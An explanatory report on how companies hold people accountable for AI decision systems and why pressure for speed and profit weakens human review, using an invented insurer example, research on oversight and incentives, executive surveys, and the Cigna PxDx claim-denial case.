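# Accountability and efficiency in companies that let AI make decisions

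## What oversight do companies place around AI that makes decisions?

Banks use software to approve loans, employers to screen applicants, retailers to set prices, and insurers to decide whether to pay claims. Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote. An AI decision system instead uses a learned model, which a computer has fitted to past cases, to make or recommend decisions about people, money or operations. The definition includes recommendations because staff may follow them so regularly that the recommendation settles the matter. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, also uses a broad definition, counting any machine-based system whose output influences decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reports that 83% of the 93 health insurers that answered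 a survey by US state regulators were actively using AI, though that figure covers every use and not only decisions on claims.

Accountability means that a named person or body must explain an AI system's decision, answer for it, and correct it if it was wrong. Software cannot pay compensation or be dismissed, so this duty stays with people. Under EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the EU's insurance authority, an insurer is ultimately responsible for the AI it uses, whether it built or bought it.

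*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility within a company across four steps that a single computer screen can blur together: predicting, recommending, deciding and carrying out. The model's owner is responsible for the accuracy of a prediction. Whoever adopts a recommendation is responsible for using judgement in doing so. If that person merely rubber-stamps it, responsibility for the decision passes back to whoever is responsible for the recommendation. The company is responsible for carrying out the decision, including whether anyone can undo it. This proposal is not settled law.

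Companies try to meet the duty with several checks at once, such as testing before launch, review of decisions, monitoring or audit. Each of these checks is an oversight layer. EIOPA holds that no single measure makes the use of AI responsible, and that the mix should match the risk, with little oversight for a system that barely affects customers and much more for one that can harm them.

### One claim and seven layers

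This example uses an invented insurer and made-up round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. The insurer's AI system makes 10,000 claim decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. A person takes five minutes to review one decision, at a cost of $4. Each wrong decision does $2,000 of harm, of which the insurer bears $200 and claimants and other people outside the company bear $1,800.

Suppose a customer of this insurer claims $2,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe. The policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. The system misreads the plumber's report, attributes the damage to a slow leak, and concludes that the claim should be refused.

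The earliest chance to prevent this came in testing before launch, months before the pipe burst. The data scientists who built the model, and ideally a separate team, ran it on old claims it had not learned from and compared its answers with those of experienced staff. The Wisconsin office suggests this comparison, along with a check of whether the model performs the same after launch as it did in development. Testers see error rates and can hold back a bad model, but they cannot tell from 100 errors in 10,000 old claims which future customers it will fail.

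A committee with members from claims, compliance, legal, actuarial and data science then typically decides whether to deploy the system. It sees the test results and an assessment of what the system could do to customers, including how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how far it acts on its own. The committee can refuse the launch or attach limits to it, for instance by letting the system pay claims unaided but never refuse one. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, insurance regulators have begun asking companies at this stage to name who can approve a model, who can challenge its output and who can intervene when its performance gets worse.

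In per-decision review, a person looks at this particular claim. A claims handler opens the file, sees the plumber's report beside the system's recommendation, and can override the system, replacing its decision with another. No other layer of oversight can stop this error before the refusal letter goes out. But the handler has to read the report and resist automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. If the handler accepts the recommendation without checking it, or the insurer does not send this type of claim to a handler at all, the letter goes out.

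Monitoring reveals patterns across many decisions. Analysts track refusal rates, overrides, complaints and the results of spot checks, partly to detect model drift, the decay in a model's performance as the world moves away from the data it learned from. They can see a sudden rise in refused water damage claims, but not one wrong refusal among 10,000 decisions. They can respond to such a rise by changing a threshold, narrowing the system's use or adding human review, which helps later customers. Coverager lists these remedies in *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*.

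The customer with the ruined floor has to appeal. A complaints handler then reviews the file with anything the customer has added, perhaps a second letter from the plumber, and can reverse the refusal and pay. EIOPA expects insurers to offer this kind of redress. However, it depends on the customer appealing, and Darapaneni and colleagues point out that individual complaints procedures are worst at handling harm that is small for each person and large in total. Appeals also give a skewed picture of the system's errors, since nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

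Internal auditors come in later still. They examine records to see who approved the model, whether reviewers ever disagreed with it, and what anyone did when an alarm went off. Coverager distinguishes companies that answer such questions with policies from those that answer with evidence, and the auditors have to find out which kind theirs is. They cannot switch the system off; they report to management and the board, and someone there has to act.

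The board sees summaries, in which the kitchen floor claim is a small part of a percentage, but it has the widest powers in the company. It decides how much risk the company will accept, it can withdraw the system, and the senior managers who run the AI programme answer to it. The layers of oversight with more power therefore see less of each decision. The claims handler can see everything about the claim but can change only that claim, while the directors could halt all 10,000 decisions without reading any of them.

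### In, on and over the loop

People who design or regulate these arrangements describe them by where a person stands in relation to a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent accidental harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave acts; and to machine learning, where human answers become training data. Darapaneni and colleagues set out three positions, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

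| Position | What the person does | At the insurer | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | A handler signs every refusal | Approval turns into a reflex when volume is high |
| On the loop | Watches and steps in on exceptions | A supervisor can pull back a refusal before it goes out | Attention fades and alerts pile up |
| Over the loop | Sets aims and reviews aggregate results | The board sets limits and reads quarterly figures | Harm to individuals comes to light late |

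They recommend combining the positions according to the stakes, with a person in the loop only for large sums or vulnerable customers.

Approving AI decisions is easily confused with monitoring them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by asking whether the process can produce a decision without the person. When an AI refuses a claim, for example, a handler who must approve the refusal letter before it goes out is in the loop, however routine the approval has become. If the letter goes out at six o'clock unless a supervisor objects, the supervisor is on the loop. When half the staff are ill, claims that need approval pile up and customers wait, whereas a system that only allows for objections keeps issuing decisions with nobody watching them.

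Baum and Laux also sort people on the loop by when they can act: in real time, afterwards by reading logs and adjusting the system, or beforehand by setting its operating limits. Much of what Darapaneni and colleagues place over the loop falls into the last two groups, so the terms are not yet settled. Only real-time intervention lets someone step in before a decision takes effect, which is what matters to the customer.

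Some researchers would drop the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies and commentators use it to suggest safety without examining what the human does, much as "greenwashing" suggests care for the environment. They accept that the phrase fits some settings, but not the decision systems that dominate today. Their complaint fairly applies to the insurer too, since its brochure could describe a claims handler as a human in the loop whether that person had five minutes and the authority to override or ten seconds and a single button.

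### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person's answers can change the result. It models them using an "oracle machine", a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine with no output does not count.

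In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries, so its output would be the same whoever monitored it, and that person can only let it proceed or stop it. In *endpoint action*, the machine makes exactly one real query and then halts, and the person's answer is the output. In *involved interaction*, it makes more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the person and machine take turns working on the problem. (Mathematicians would call these a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.) The paper gives the example of a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the whole trip with the driver, starting with where and when to go.

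The claim for the ruined floor allows the same range of oversight. A handler might be able only to release or block the refusal. With more control, the handler could choose between full payment, part payment and refusal. In the fullest version, the system would prompt the handler early on to decide whether the plumber's report describes a burst or a leak, and every later step would depend on the answer.

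Chiodo and colleagues admit that counting questions is not quite enough to tell the arrangements apart. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options, about a million, so it formally counts as endpoint action. The two differ in practice because anybody could answer the questions but no person could use the list.

These categories do not match those of Baum and Laux. A handler who must click "approve" for each refusal to go ahead, and whose only other option is to block it, is fully in the loop by Baum and Laux's test because the process waits. Chiodo and colleagues would classify the same handler as a trivial monitor. A company can therefore truthfully describe its arrangement as human in the loop while giving the human almost no influence.

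A person who can stop an AI system also needs enough time to do so. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over if needed, an arrangement that Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. The operator was looking down, and the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, about the minimum time a person needs to react. Criminal liability fell on the operator, not the company. Researchers call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could barely control.

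Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each question reveals some of the machine's reasoning and gives the person a chance to correct it. They concede that longer exchanges improve explanation but make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad outcome, though this argument is theoretical and not based on measurement. Working through a claim together would also surely take longer than the insurer's five minutes. Chiodo and colleagues set the extra time aside because they are concerned with safety, not average performance.

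### Three lines

Many large companies divide these jobs according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. The institute issued a new version in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, and Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure stayed the same. The first line is the business itself, which runs the operation and owns its risks. At the insurer, this is the claims department, including its handlers. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. The board oversees all three lines.

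Each line is more independent than the one before, but independence is most fragile in the middle line. The risk specialists help management make decisions, so they are, in the words of the IIA's earlier text, "never fully independent from management". Auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and declining to vouch for work they recently ran. Appeals have no obvious place in the scheme. If the complaints team reports to the head of claims, a customer's appeal goes back to the department that made the mistake.

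The lines also have to share information with one another, and mostly they do so poorly. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Only 9% reported a mature effort to coordinate the checks of different departments, and 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. At the insurer, the complaints team might overturn dozens of water-damage refusals in a month without the analysts who monitor the model hearing of it.

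### A brake, or a condition of going fast

One of two competing views is that this oversight makes companies less efficient. The insurer's system makes 9,900 correct decisions a day. When a handler reviews one of them, the review takes five minutes and costs $4, and the customer waits for a decision that doesn't change. Reviewing every decision would take more than 830 hours of staff time a day.

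The other view is that oversight makes large-scale automation safe enough to use. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) mostly treat a human in the loop as today's default and expect to move towards a human on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. On this view, early checks produce evidence that lets a company drop some of them later. The interviews record what practitioners expect, which is weaker evidence than cases of companies that dropped checks without harm.

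The two views disagree more about the benefit of checking than about its cost. If handlers catch most of the 100 wrong decisions a day, the insurer can give the system more work with some confidence. If they catch few, the insurer is paying for checks that slow the work and add little safety.

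## Why does pressure for speed and profit weaken oversight?

Managers usually weaken the checks on an AI system without meaning to, while trying to control visible costs, meet targets or keep to an announced launch date. This can happen in five ways, and a company that misjudges the cause will probably choose a remedy that has no effect.

### The company pays for the check but bears little of the harm

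The insurer pays the full $4 cost of having a handler review a claim but gets only part of the benefit. A wrong decision does $2,000 of harm, of which the insurer bears only $200. The rest falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. Because only 1 decision in 100 is wrong, even a handler who catches every mistake saves the insurer an average of just $2 per review, while saving everyone, including the insurer, a total of $20. A manager who cuts these reviews therefore saves the company money.

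Even the insurer's own share of the harm is hard to see in its accounts. The handler's wages appear this month, but the cost of a wrong refusal appears only when the customer wins an appeal or a court awards damages, perhaps two years later, when the manager may have moved on. If the claims department pays the handlers and the legal department pays the settlements, the head of claims can also save money in one budget by adding costs to the other.

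A real insurer's share of the cost would also depend on the type of mistake. It bears the whole cost of a wrongful payment but little of the cost of a wrongful refusal. Commercial pressure alone would therefore lead it to check payments more closely than refusals, which wouldn't help the customer with the ruined floor.

### Managers can measure speed more easily than care

A dashboard can show how many claims each handler closed in an hour, but not whether the handler read the supporting documents, such as a plumber's report. Careless reviews are especially hard to detect when the AI system was right, because they end in the same click as careful ones. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an employer rewards one task and cannot measure another that competes with it, workers shift their effort toward the rewarded task.

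In a simplified version of their model, a handler divides effort between speed, *s*, meaning work beyond an ordinary pace, and care, *c*. The insurer pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of speed. It cannot pay for care, because it cannot observe it, but the handler takes some care anyway out of professional pride or concern for claimants. Call the value of that satisfaction *m* per unit of care. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it the handler makes, and the two tasks compete, because a minute spent reading is a minute not spent closing files. A number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they compete. The handler chooses *s* and *c* to get the largest possible value of

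*bs* + *mc* − ½*s*² − ½*c*² − *ksc*

The first two terms are the rewards and the rest is the cost of effort. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings exactly as much reward as it costs, so *b* = *s* + *kc* and *m* = *c* + *ks*. Solving these equations gives, as long as neither answer is negative,

*s* = (*b* − *km*) / (1 − *k*²)  and  *c* = (*m* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²)

The bonus has a minus sign in front of it in the formula for care. Raising it therefore reduces care, although nobody asked for less care and the handler's concern for claimants hasn't changed. With *k* at ½ and *m* at 6, the formulas give these results:

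| Bonus for speed | Effort on speed | Effort on care |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

As the bonus rises from 6 to 12, the manager sees speed triple. Nothing on the dashboard shows that checking has stopped.

A sensible employer would anticipate this and offer a smaller bonus. Each extra unit of speed reduces care by *k* units, so if a unit of speed is worth *v* to the company and a unit of care is worth *u*, the best bonus per unit of speed is *v* − *ku*. When care is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero, and the company should pay a flat salary even though it can measure speed perfectly. This result comes from the 1991 paper, whose full model also allows for noisy measurements and workers who dislike risk. But *u* includes only the value of care to the company. An insurer that bears a tenth of the harm will count roughly a tenth of what care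 is worth and set the bonus too high.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that employers should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another, so that strong rewards for the first do not pull effort away from the second. At the insurer, the people who review refusals would then have no target for claims closed. Another remedy is to make care measurable. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found several recent studies in which companies had made good documentation of model evaluations part of some employees' performance targets, and those employees kept documenting even though the work was laborious. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this result, but it also predicts a problem. Documents are the part of care that a manager can count, so staff with a target for documents may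 write more of them and think less about what they contain.

### Rivals' launches cut into the time for review

Suppose an insurer's competitor advertises that it settles claims in minutes, and the insurer's board promises customers the same by 1 March. Managers count back from that date and set aside eight weeks for testing, the last step before launch. Building the model takes three weeks longer than planned. Nobody wants to move the launch because the advertising is already booked, so testing is cut to five weeks, although no one has decided that five weeks is enough.

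Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls this "temporal compression" and argues that reviews under such conditions tend to keep their procedures but lose their substance. Similarly, practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said they often had to fit their evaluations into timetables and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Some said they could check for bias only superficially, even though they knew how to do a deeper analysis.

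Short tests are worst at finding rare errors. If the system misreads plumbers' reports in 1 claim out of every 1,000, a test on 3,000 old claims has about a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake, while a test on 500 has about a 39% chance. At five minutes of an experienced handler's time per claim, the larger test takes 250 hours and the smaller one about 42, so a tight schedule favors the smaller one. Both tests would produce almost the same overall error rate, so the committee that approves the launch might not notice that the smaller test was more likely to miss rare errors.

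Competition also makes it hard for one company to keep testing for longer than its rivals. If both insurers plan to test for eight weeks, one that cuts testing to five has three weeks to win customers from the other. Each therefore has a reason to cut, whatever the other does, and they can end up with the same market shares as before and less testing than either wanted. A rule binding both insurers would remove the problem, but a code of ethics at one would not. The argument depends on customers caring who launches first. In home insurance, where most people think about claims only when they have one, a few weeks may matter much less than the board believes.

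### Reviewers can object but cannot stop the launch

A tester might still find the misread reports a week before the planned launch and write to the head of claims, who has promised the launch to the board. The head of claims could read the memo and launch on time anyway, with a note to fix the problem in the next version. The review process would have worked as designed but had no effect on the decision.

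Bank supervisors use the term *effective challenge* for criticism of a model by people with the competence, independence and authority to get it changed or stopped. The tester had competence and independence but not authority. Frimpong describes ethics teams in the same position, visible in company reports but only advisory in practice, and adds that responsibility is often split across engineering, legal, policy and product departments, so nobody is clearly responsible for the objection. People who are overruled may also stop objecting. Research on "organisational silence", which Frimpong draws on, suggests that employees stop raising concerns when they expect no result or fear the consequences. Managers may then take the lack of objections as a sign that the system is safe.

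Companies differ on who can halt a project that breaks their safety and ethics rules. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at large US technology companies, and 50% said that their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt an important or profitable project on their own authority. Another 42% said that the board or chief executive would have to step in or approve. The chief executive is often the one pushing for AI projects. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 senior technology executives around the world, 80% reported that their chief executive was driving the company's AI transformation. Where the chief executive must also approve a halt, a reviewer may have to request a delay from the same person who set the deadline.

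Giving reviewers an absolute veto creates the opposite problem, because a reviewer who is blamed for scandals but gets no credit for fast, accurate service has a strong incentive to block launches. Customers with straightforward claims then wait longer for their money. A compromise is to let the reviewer stop a launch and the board restart it, provided that a named director signs the decision and records the reasons, so that auditors at least know whom to ask later.

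### Exceptions become routine

The four mechanisms so far could all take effect within a single week. Researchers who study accidents have described a slower one, in which each step is small and almost everyone involved behaves reasonably.

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Erik Hollnagel explains that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency because nobody has time to be thorough about everything (ETTO stands for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off"). They use rules of thumb such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check this later". These shortcuts usually work, so people keep using them. Hollnagel points out that managers praise the same shortcut as efficiency when all goes well and condemn it as carelessness after an accident. At the insurer, the system is right 99% of the time, so a handler who approves 50 recommendations without reading the files has about a 60% chance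 of making no mistake. If there is a mistake, the handler may never hear of it, because the customer's appeal goes to the complaints team.

Hollnagel's rules of thumb are particularly risky when there are several successive layers of oversight. The testers can assume that a handler will see each refusal, while the handler assumes that the testers would have found anything serious.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen explained why these trade-offs tend to move companies towards accidents. He described work as having three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the staff cannot cope with the workload, or an accident happens. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures move work towards the accident boundary, and only safety rules and training counter them. People notice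 at once when money or energy runs short, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident. Backup defences make this worse, because weakening one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

Diane Vaughan described how such a drift can change what a group regards as normal. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns the US space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in one of the booster rockets. On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to these seals that the design did not allow for. They investigated, found reasons to think that the remaining margin was adequate, and flew again. After each safe return they came to expect that level of damage, so slightly worse damage on a later flight seemed only a small departure. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".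 She argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, while pressure on the programme shaped what those rules came to permit. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule.

The insurer could drift in the same way after a storm. Claims double for a week, and the head of claims cuts the review time for small claims from five minutes to three. Complaints don't rise that month, because customers take time to appeal. Three minutes becomes the standard for small claims, then for all claims, and in the next storm the department makes further cuts from there. An auditor who compares this year's practice with last year's finds only a modest change.

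On Vaughan's account, weak checks are not always the result of greed. Heavier liability should help if the insurer bears too little of the harm, but if staff sincerely believe that three minutes is enough, it may do little until someone shows them the errors they missed. The evidence for drift comes mainly from detailed studies of disasters, though, where the investigator knows the outcome and can pick out the steps that led to it. Fewer books cover organisations that drifted for years without an accident or tightened their rules after a scare. Insurers have one advantage over the shuttle engineers in testing the idea, because their software can log how long each review took and whether the handler changed anything.

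### Evidence from inside companies

Deng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that these pressures are common. They reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The review found severely understaffed teams, engineers assigned to building models when fairness testing also needed them, and specialist jobs that were often insecure. Senior managers frequently resisted people who argued for responsible-AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with better resources. Others stayed but worried that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

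According to several of the studies, the pressure was worse in start-ups than in large technology companies. People in small firms recognised the value of testing for bias but could do little of it while their firms were struggling to survive. This suggests that cost and competition explain weak oversight better than the attitudes of large corporations do.

The same review records considerable progress. Before about 2022, fairness testing was mostly done by individual enthusiasts or in reaction to bad publicity, and some developers found bias in their systems by chance. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, established testing procedures, internal audits, mandatory checklists and committees with members from several departments. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in both 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. However, studies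 of regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without providing the expertise or support to do it properly.

These findings are strong evidence that the problem is widespread, but weak evidence of how much damage it does. A count of studies that mention low priority does not measure how much checking companies left undone or how many people were harmed. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Many of the interviewees worked on responsible AI themselves, which may have inclined them to say it needed more resources. The participants came largely from the United States, Britain and Europe. They also mostly built AI systems, so the review has less evidence about people who use finished systems, such as claims handlers. Still, so many researchers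 heard the same complaint, across six years and many companies, that it probably has some basis.

Frimpong examines competition by comparing governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The paper defines "ethics suppression" as keeping formal ethical oversight that has little effect on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look good to outsiders. Frimpong concludes that strong competition can weaken oversight even in companies with established responsible AI programmes.

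All four companies faced intense competition, so comparing them cannot show that competition weakened oversight. Public documents also leave out most of what happened in meetings, including objections that managers accepted and launches that they quietly postponed. Because the study starts from well-known disputes at the four companies, it was bound to find conflict at each. Frimpong presents the design as a way to explore how organisations work rather than to isolate causes, and says that some companies may keep strong oversight under pressure. The paper is most useful as a list of warning signs, such as shorter reviews or objections that never reach anyone with authority.

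### Polls of executives

In its March poll, EY reported that 85% of the technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, but the wording makes this figure less dramatic than it looks. The speed option meant launching quickly and improving step by step, while managing regulatory and ethical risks along the way. The alternative was "exhaustive" vetting before launch and "total" alignment with regulation, so a company with a good but limited testing programme could honestly choose speed. The same leaders also estimated that 52% of AI projects at department level were running without formal approval or oversight. This is more worrying, because a committee cannot hold back a system it does not know about.

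A second survey came closer to asking about conduct. In September, EY (2026) announced that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. It had surveyed 202 senior AI executives at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 98% said they had formal policies for governing AI. Yet 47%, or about 95 people, said that their organisation had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment (EconoTimes, 2026; Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Written policies were not enough to prevent these bypasses, but the survey cannot distinguish rare emergencies from the routine exceptions that Vaughan described, because one bypass in three years and one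 every month would both count as a yes.

IBM found a similar gap in its larger survey, which ran from January to April 2026 and covered 19 industries. In that survey, 77% of technology executives said their organisation was adopting AI faster than it could govern it, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In a survey by the audit and advisory firm Grant Thornton, nearly 8 in 10 executives said their company could not pass an audit of its AI governance, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026). Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that 67% of the 3,700 respondents to a survey by the security company Trend Micro had felt pressed to approve AI projects despite security concerns.

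EY sells advice on AI governance, IBM sells software for it, Grant Thornton sells audits and Trend Micro sells security, so each has an interest in finding that companies need help. That is a reason to be wary of the headlines and of vague questions about whether governance is "keeping pace". It casts less doubt on the 47%, since executives gain little by falsely saying that their own company broke its rules. However, the polls all rely on self-reports, and none of the firms checked the answers against project files.

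EY's next poll seems to show the opposite. In December, EY (2026) announced that senior leaders were willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their companies' data, govern autonomous systems and reduce dependence on a single supplier. Attitudes may have changed during the year, but the polls had different questions and respondents, and it is easier to say you would accept a delay than to accept one in the week of a launch. A data leak or a supplier's price increase would also hurt the company itself, so companies that slow down to avoid these losses are acting as the externality argument predicts. They may not take the same care to avoid wrongly refusing a customer's claim.

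Checks cause delays, which helps explain why people go around them. In a survey of 1,200 business leaders by OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year, EconoTimes reports. A third had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes took too long to arrive. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes another IBM survey, in which 75% of executives said that governance, risk or compliance work had delayed action based on AI. Making a slow check stricter can therefore reduce a company's oversight if staff respond by avoiding it.

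### When oversight pays for itself

Although oversight costs money, it can also be profitable, because a company that catches errors early avoids lawsuits and fines and keeps its customers. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use such arguments to persuade their managers. They also found that current and expected regulation is a powerful argument, because legal departments already have the attention of senior leaders. In some of the studies, work on making AI explainable gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it.

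Several surveys link better controls with better results. IBM reports that organisations which build controls into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents and 18% higher operating margins than those relying on manual governance. EY found in 2025 that companies which monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. Weak control can be expensive. In an EY survey of nearly 1,000 executives, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, more than three in five said that AI risks had cost their organisation at least $1 million. EY put the total at $4.3 billion.

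These findings don't show that oversight caused the profits. A well-run company is likely to have good monitoring and healthy margins, and a rich one can afford more monitoring. EconoTimes makes the same point about a KPMG survey that had similar results. The most recent figures suggest that many companies don't act as if they believe in the link. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, 41% said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could make or approve important business decisions. Only 6% said that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

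The companies surveyed for IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) expect to run an average of 1,661 AI agents each by 2027. The report argues that people cannot approve decisions one at a time on that scale, and it recommends building limits into the system instead, including what an agent may access and when it must stop. If that is right, some of the human review that companies are dropping was never going to last, and dropping it does not prove that they have stopped caring about oversight. But a company under pressure can drop human review and postpone building the limits.

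Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also warn that companies which justify responsible AI by its returns tend to concentrate on the parts that make money or that outsiders can see. An insurer might publish a set of responsible AI principles, which costs little and may attract customers, but still give its claims handlers only three minutes per claim.

Whether oversight withstands pressure for speed and profit will depend mostly on how quickly and visibly the harm affects the company. Oversight is more likely to withstand that pressure when a mistake costs the company its own money, a regulator can suspend the product, or a large customer can demand evidence. An employer buying health insurance for 20,000 staff can ask how many refusals the insurer reversed on appeal, and switch insurers if it is dissatisfied with the answer. AI errors may also be easier to expose. A system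 that misreads one plumber's report will probably misread others in the same way, and a lawyer or journalist can build a stronger case from 500 similar refusals than from 500 unrelated mistakes by tired staff.

Companies tend to put speed ahead of oversight when the harm to each person is small, slow to appear or hard to trace, and when they believe a rival is about to launch. Someone buying home insurance can compare prices in minutes but has little way to compare how carefully insurers handle claims, and usually finds out only after making one. Job applicants are in an even weaker position because they are not the employer's customers and rarely learn why they were rejected. The employer, in turn, never sees how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Reputation and customer demand therefore give the employer little reason to check its screening system, so the motivation has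 to come from the law or the conscience of the people who run it.

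## What happened where companies cut or rushed human review?

Two American health insurers, a property website and Facebook's parent company have each faced criticism for letting software take over work that people used to do, or that the company had promised people would do. Leaked documents, court filings and the companies' replies make it possible to reconstruct much of what happened. Three of the four cases led to lawsuits, none of which had reached trial by the autumn of 2026, so much of this account is still allegation.

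### Cigna

The health insurer Cigna checks some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a clinic bills for a test, it gives a code for the patient's diagnosis, and the software looks up whether Cigna considers the test medically necessary for that diagnosis. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who can deny it. PxDx follows a list that people wrote and has no learned model, so it is simpler than an AI decision system, but the doctor is in the same position as a claims handler who must approve an AI system's refusals.

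Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organisation, reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, or about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

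Cigna built PxDx to save money on small bills. Denying a claim in the ordinary way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so for a cheap test it made more sense to pay. PxDx made denials almost free. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after staff estimated in a 2014 presentation that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. The staff also expected "a negative customer experience".

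A full review would probably have cost Cigna more than the $135 it saved by denying the claim. Its realistic alternative to a quick denial was therefore to pay. A rule forcing its doctors to read every file might have led Cigna to pay more claims without its doctors reading many more files.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is what the test was supposed to find. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. In a different part of Cigna's business, appeals had overturned about 80% of the denials that patients challenged, according to a letter from a member of Congress that ProPublica reported. Patients with strong cases are more likely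 to appeal, so this figure is not the error rate for all denials.

The medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure in Cigna's other reviews. Debby Day, a medical director who had worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses told her to work faster even though she was catching serious mistakes in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected it and prevented a likely denial. This is one former employee's account, but it matches what the Holmström and Milgrom model predicts when managers measure speed but not mistakes caught.

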